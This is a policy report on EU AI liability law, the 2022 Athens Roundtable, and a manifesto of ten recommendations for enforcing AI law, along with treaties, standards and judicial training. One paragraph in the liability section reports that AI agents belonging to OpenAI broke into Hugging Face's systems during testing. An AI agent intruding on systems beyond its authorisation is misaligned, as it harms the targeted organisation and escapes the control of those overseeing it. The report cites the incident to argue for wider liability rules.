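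The 2024 directive does not give the institute what it asked for. Lawyers call it "no-fault" liability, but the patient must still prove a defect. If software misses three tumours in every hundred when good radiologists miss five, a court might well decide that it is as safe as the public can expect, and the three patients would get nothing. Under full strict liability, the operator would compensate all three and recover the cost through its prices or insurance.

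That is kinder to the patients, but it could make an AI tool more expensive than a less accurate doctor. A hospital would pay for every tumour its software missed, but for a radiologist's misses only when the radiologist was careless. It might therefore keep the radiologist and miss more tumours. This objection is strong where AI replaces a person whose errors are known. It is weaker against the institute's own example, a health chatbot that encourages a patient to harm herself, since no competent nurse would do that.

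A study that the Parliament published in July 2025 concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and that the EU needed a separate strict liability regime for it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

### What became of the two proposals

By then the Commission had abandoned the AI Liability Directive. It announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. The article argues that American pressure may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

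Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave another reason, arguing that the directive would have produced fragmented rules across the member states, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported. This is awkward, because the Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to prevent fragmentation. But she had a point, since the directive set only a minimum and countries could have kept rules that were more favourable to victims.

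Opinion in the other institutions was mixed. Poland, which held the Council presidency in early 2025, had wanted to continue work on the text (European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page). In the Parliament's consumer protection committee, the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew group and the far-right Patriots rejected the proposal that February (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October (European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). On 3 December the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the decision in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

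The argument revived in October 2026, when Commissioner Jozef Síkela, at a debate in the Parliament, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" for the withdrawal and pointed to the AI Act and the new product rules as partial substitutes. Brando Benifei, who was due to send closing remarks to the 2022 roundtable, had recently objected that the AI Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports both positions. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

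That summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive, because it compensates only individuals. Even an individual might have trouble claiming for harm from an AI system still in testing, since the directive covers products that a company has put on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, the Green MEP who had argued for an AI Office in 2022, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run risky experiments.

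The Product Liability Directive passed much more easily. The Parliament and the Council signed it on 23 October 2024, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The original text applied to products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026", meaning from the 10th. In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so that the rules would apply from the same date as the deadline for national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new product liability law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December, and that consumers can also claim for lost data.

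Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. A patient whose hospital bought its diagnostic software in 2025 may therefore still have to argue that software is a product. An update or the system's continued learning could bring the software under the new directive, but only if the change is substantial enough to make it legally a new product.

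## What recommendations were put before the meeting?

The main proposals before the roundtable were the ten recommendations of the enforcement manifesto, which a group of mostly European and American experts had presented in Rome seven weeks earlier. No resolution or agreed list of recommendations from the meeting has been found, and nothing in the programme suggests that the organisers planned to adopt one. Individual speakers may also have made proposals, but there is almost no record of them. Duke Science & Society's *AI Enforcement Trends and Challenges* (2022), for example, gives the title of a five-minute keynote by the Duke professor Lee Tiedrich, but not its text.

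The Athens Roundtable listed the manifesto in the programme as one of its own "operational solutions", along with an online course for judges and a project on AI benchmarks.

### Who wrote the manifesto

Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department, set up the group behind the manifesto, the Transatlantic Reflection Group, with Konstantinos Karachalios and Nicolas Economou. Economou ran H5, a New York company, and sat on the roundtable's steering committee. The idea dates from late 2020, according to Nemitz (2021) in *Democracy through law*, and the founders still had the January 2021 storming of the US Capitol in mind when they sent out invitations. From March the group met online for two hours on the last Friday of each month.

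The Transatlantic Reflection Group's first text, *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021), set out 17 demands about what laws should contain, on subjects from competition and tax to military AI. The second manifesto dealt with how to enforce such laws.

The group drafted the manifesto in seven online meetings between June and September 2022, exchanging written revisions in between. Members reached agreement in Rome on 8 and 9 October and presented the text on 10 October, according to Carnegie Council's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022). Five of the 14 contributors had worked on the first manifesto. Many were academics, such as Julie Cohen of Georgetown and Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Three worked for The Future Society, the roundtable's co-organiser, and one for UNESCO, a co-host.

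None of the group's 14 members came from a large technology company. The head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Italy and a regional leader of Confindustria, the Italian employers' federation, took part in the Rome symposium, but John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists them separately from the members. The "consensus" the group announced was therefore among people who already favoured stronger regulation, and is weak evidence of what companies would have accepted.

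The *European Law Journal* published the manifesto on 26 October 2023, as beSpacific's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of ‘Artificial Intelligence’* (2023) noted. By then the Parliament had already adopted its position on the AI Act, although the manifesto had been public for a year.

### The ten recommendations

The first three of the ten recommendations are about the rules themselves, and the other seven deal mainly with how authorities and the public can detect, prove and respond to a breach. John Cabot University gives each recommendation in a single line, and the 2021 manifesto contains some of the reasoning.

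1. Implement international agreements on AI and translate them into national laws and standards. UNESCO's member states had approved a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but such a text does not bind a company until a parliament turns it into law.
2. Establish new laws and governance mechanisms for AI. This is a task for legislators, and the AI Act was the obvious example in 2022.
3. Ban uses of AI that violate fundamental rights, and enforce the bans. A clear ban spares a regulator the argument over whether a company managed a risk well enough. In 2021 the group had been especially worried about biometric profiling and software that claims to recognise emotions.
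4. Support coordinated technical standards, benchmarks and certificates of compliance. If the law requires a hiring tool to be accurate, its provider and the inspector need to measure accuracy in the same way.
5. Build the capacity of institutions to enforce the law. The first manifesto had asked governments to give supervisory authorities the mandate, skills and money to understand how AI affects their own fields.
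6. Put the public interest above claims of intellectual property. A company under investigation may otherwise refuse to show its model or training data because they are trade secrets.
7. Launch a transatlantic observatory for reports of AI incidents. Without one, an authority in Lisbon may never learn that a tool on its market has already failed in Chicago.
8. Give academics, civil society and the public a meaningful part in oversight and enforcement. A rejected job applicant sees only her own result, but a university team could send a hiring tool hundreds of matched CVs and find a pattern.
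9. Invest in trustworthy AI tools that help authorities enforce regulatory law. A labour inspectorate might use one to search thousands of hiring decisions for signs of bias.
10. Sanction companies and executives that break the law or use AI to undermine the rule of law. A company can treat a fine as a business cost, whereas an executive would feel a personal penalty directly. "Undermining the rule of law" would need a much tighter definition before a court could punish anyone for it.

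The roundtable allotted 20 minutes to these recommendations, between the first day's two panels on the AI Act. Nemitz was to discuss the manifesto with Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Francesco Lapenta of John Cabot University was to moderate. Their one question in the programme was "Can we ensure effective and legitimate enforcement of laws concerning AI systems?" Nemitz and Lapenta had coordinated the manifesto, but Slaughter had not helped to write it. As a serving regulator, she was well placed to say which recommendations an agency could carry out. The FTC announced her appearance, but no record of her remarks has surfaced.

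### Money, secrets and the Atlantic

The fifth recommendation, on capacity, matters most because several of the others depend on it. An authority gains little from a right to inspect a company's model if none of its staff can test one, and it can't act on incident reports that nobody has time to read.

Skilled staff are expensive, and AI companies compete for the same people. The group had suggested a source of money in 2021, when it called for taxes that would make the main beneficiaries of the digital economy help pay for public infrastructure and the social damage their technologies cause. But tax is among the hardest subjects to agree on in the EU, where common tax rules usually need every member state's consent.

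Later events support the group's diagnosis. In its *European Commission Manifesto* (March 2024), the Future of Life Institute was still asking the next Commission to give the new AI Office adequate resources. Lawmakers also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because of trouble setting up national supervision.

The ninth recommendation offers a partial solution, since software could help a small staff decide where to look first. An authority would still have to check the software for the same faults it looks for in other systems, and a person would still have to prepare the case. If the authority bought the tool from a company it supervises, it would also have a conflict of interest.

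The scope of the sixth recommendation is harder to settle. The 2021 manifesto said that supervisory authorities needed access to companies' algorithms and databases, and that corporate secrecy should not prevent it. That is a modest demand, because authorities can inspect this material without publishing it. But the phrase "public interest supersedes" could also be used to justify forcing a company to release its model to everyone, and a start-up's model may be the only valuable thing it owns. The Commission had chosen a narrow version twelve days before the Rome presentation, in the court disclosure rules of its proposed AI Liability Directive. That version is easier to defend and would meet most of an investigator's needs.

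The proposed observatory depended on cooperation between governments. The EU and the United States had worked together on AI standards since their Trade and Technology Council first met in September 2021, and the council's working group on AI produced a shared terminology (German Marshall Fund, 2024). A common definition of an "incident" was therefore achievable. Getting companies to report incidents is much harder, because a report can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, and the United States had no general law requiring it. An observatory could collect cases from the press and volunteers without any new law, but it would miss failures known only inside a company.

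A year before the roundtable, Nemitz told the Boston Global Forum (2021) that the kind of agreement needed for domestic rules and international cooperation was "ever less forthcoming". Participants at the London edition in 2025 were still interested in incident reports, and discussed using them as "real-time sensors" to show when AI was approaching a red line, according to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* (2025).

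### The second day: treaties

Three of the second day's online sessions were about ways to put rules into practice: international agreements, technical measurement and the training of judges. Others covered AI in defence, the effects of autonomous weapons and surveillance on human rights, US regulation (including discrimination in hiring), and how businesses could prepare for rules still in draft. No remarks from any of these sessions are on record.

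The panel on international agreements had 40 minutes to discuss how to "operationalize" such agreements and how that would differ between jurisdictions and cultures. Its speakers were Marielza Oliveira of UNESCO, Karine Perset of the OECD and Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe. The moderator was Marc Rotenberg, a contributor to the manifesto.

Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, was due to help open the roundtable's second day. Two days earlier, on 30 November, he presented UNESCO's position at a session of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting. According to the transcript, IGF's *Why Digital Transformation and AI Matter for Justice* (2022), he called the UNESCO recommendation the first instrument of its kind and stressed that 193 countries had approved it unanimously. He also asked whether states should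 allow police to use facial recognition for surveillance. The recommendation won unanimous approval partly because it is not binding, so governments that disagree about police surveillance could all support it. The OECD's principles on AI are not binding either.

The Council of Europe was working on a stronger measure, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that would bind the states that ratified it. Its drafting committee discussed a "zero draft" in September 2022 and had a deadline of November 2023, according to ICC Sweden's *Meeting Report 2nd CAI Council of Europe* (2022). The committee included representatives of all 46 member states, and the United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers. A negotiator recalled in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) that talks ended in March 2024.

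A state that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join, but it is normally bound only after it ratifies. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU signed in September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026. Another Council of Europe (2026) notice reports that Albania became the 21st signatory a month later.

The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe, Eunews reported. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in a list that already includes Albania's signature, gives no date when the treaty takes effect for the EU. So in mid-2026, more than three years after the panel met, the treaty had many signatures but had apparently not taken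 effect.

### Measurement and technical standards

Two of the three speakers on the measurement panel came from organisations that turn broad principles into tests. Elham Tabassi was a senior official at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. The third speaker, Gry Hasselbalch, was an expert on an EU outreach programme and had attended the Rome symposium. The panel was scheduled to discuss how to establish that an AI system is fit for its purpose and respects fundamental values, what benchmarks, standards, certificates and impact assessments could each contribute, and what was delaying them.

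These instruments serve different purposes. For software that ranks job applicants, a benchmark might be a fixed set of CVs on which anyone can run the tool and compare scores. A standard would specify which tests the provider must run and which records it must keep. An outside body would issue a certificate confirming that the provider followed the standard. An impact assessment would examine one employer's use of the tool and whom it might disadvantage. A good benchmark score cannot replace an impact assessment, because a tool that does well on average may still do badly with the people who apply to a particular firm.

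The roundtable was already running a project on "interoperable" benchmarks, which would let authorities in different countries compare or accept one another's results. The 2021 manifesto had called for Europe and the United States to develop testing methods together. But standards have different legal effects in the US and the EU. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

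That presumption gives technical committees considerable power. Suppose a standard allowed a hiring tool to reject qualified women slightly more often than qualified men. A provider that stayed within the limit would have a strong defence, even though no elected body had decided how much inequality was acceptable. The fourth recommendation would therefore work better alongside the eighth, with civil society groups taking part while the committees write the standards.

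The AI Act's duties for hiring tools will start only in December 2027, five years after the panel, partly because of the delay to the European standards.

### Training judges

The session on courts lasted 15 minutes. Prateek Sibal of UNESCO was to talk with Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, and Lilian Itemba, a High Court judge in Tanzania, about how judges saw the governance of AI. They were also to discuss what UNESCO and The Future Society had learned from their online course on AI and the rule of law.

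A UNESCO speaker at a December 2021 session, recorded in IGF's *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021), said the idea for the course came from participants at the 2020 roundtable. The course opened in March 2022, and its other partners included the National Judicial College, an American school for judges, and the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2022). Jelassi said at the IGF that more than 4,500 judges, prosecutors and other court staff had enrolled.

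The other speakers at that IGF session disagreed about how quickly courts should adopt AI. Ope Olugasa, who runs the Nigerian legal technology company LawPavilion, said a case could take 15 to 30 years to pass through all three levels of Nigeria's courts. His company sells software that extracts the authorities lawyers cite in their written arguments and finds related precedents.

Aishwarya Giridhar, a researcher at a Delhi university centre, was more cautious. She pointed out that when software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, the judge cannot see from the rating which factors produced it. She added that many Indian trial records are handwritten in local languages, which software still transcribed poorly. Her objections do not rule out Olugasa's tool, but they show why judges need training before relying on it, since a summary that omits a precedent looks much like a complete one.

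In a 2022 survey of 32 African countries, 90% asked for support in training their judiciary on AI, according to UNESCO's *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary*. UNESCO reported that in a 2023 study, 44% of the judges, prosecutors and other court staff who responded had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% had received training or guidelines.

A UNESCO speaker later said that close to 6,000 people took part in the first run of the course, according to Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. The same speaker said UNESCO had trained 36,000 judges and prosecutors on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists over 11 or 12 years, so the AI course had reached a large audience quickly. These figures don't measure whether anyone became better at questioning an AI system in court.

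UNESCO has since issued guidelines on the use of AI in courts and launched another free course with the University of Oxford. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and Oxford University launch global AI course for courts* describes the course, which includes a checklist that judges can use to examine an AI system and its output, including output that a party offers as evidence.
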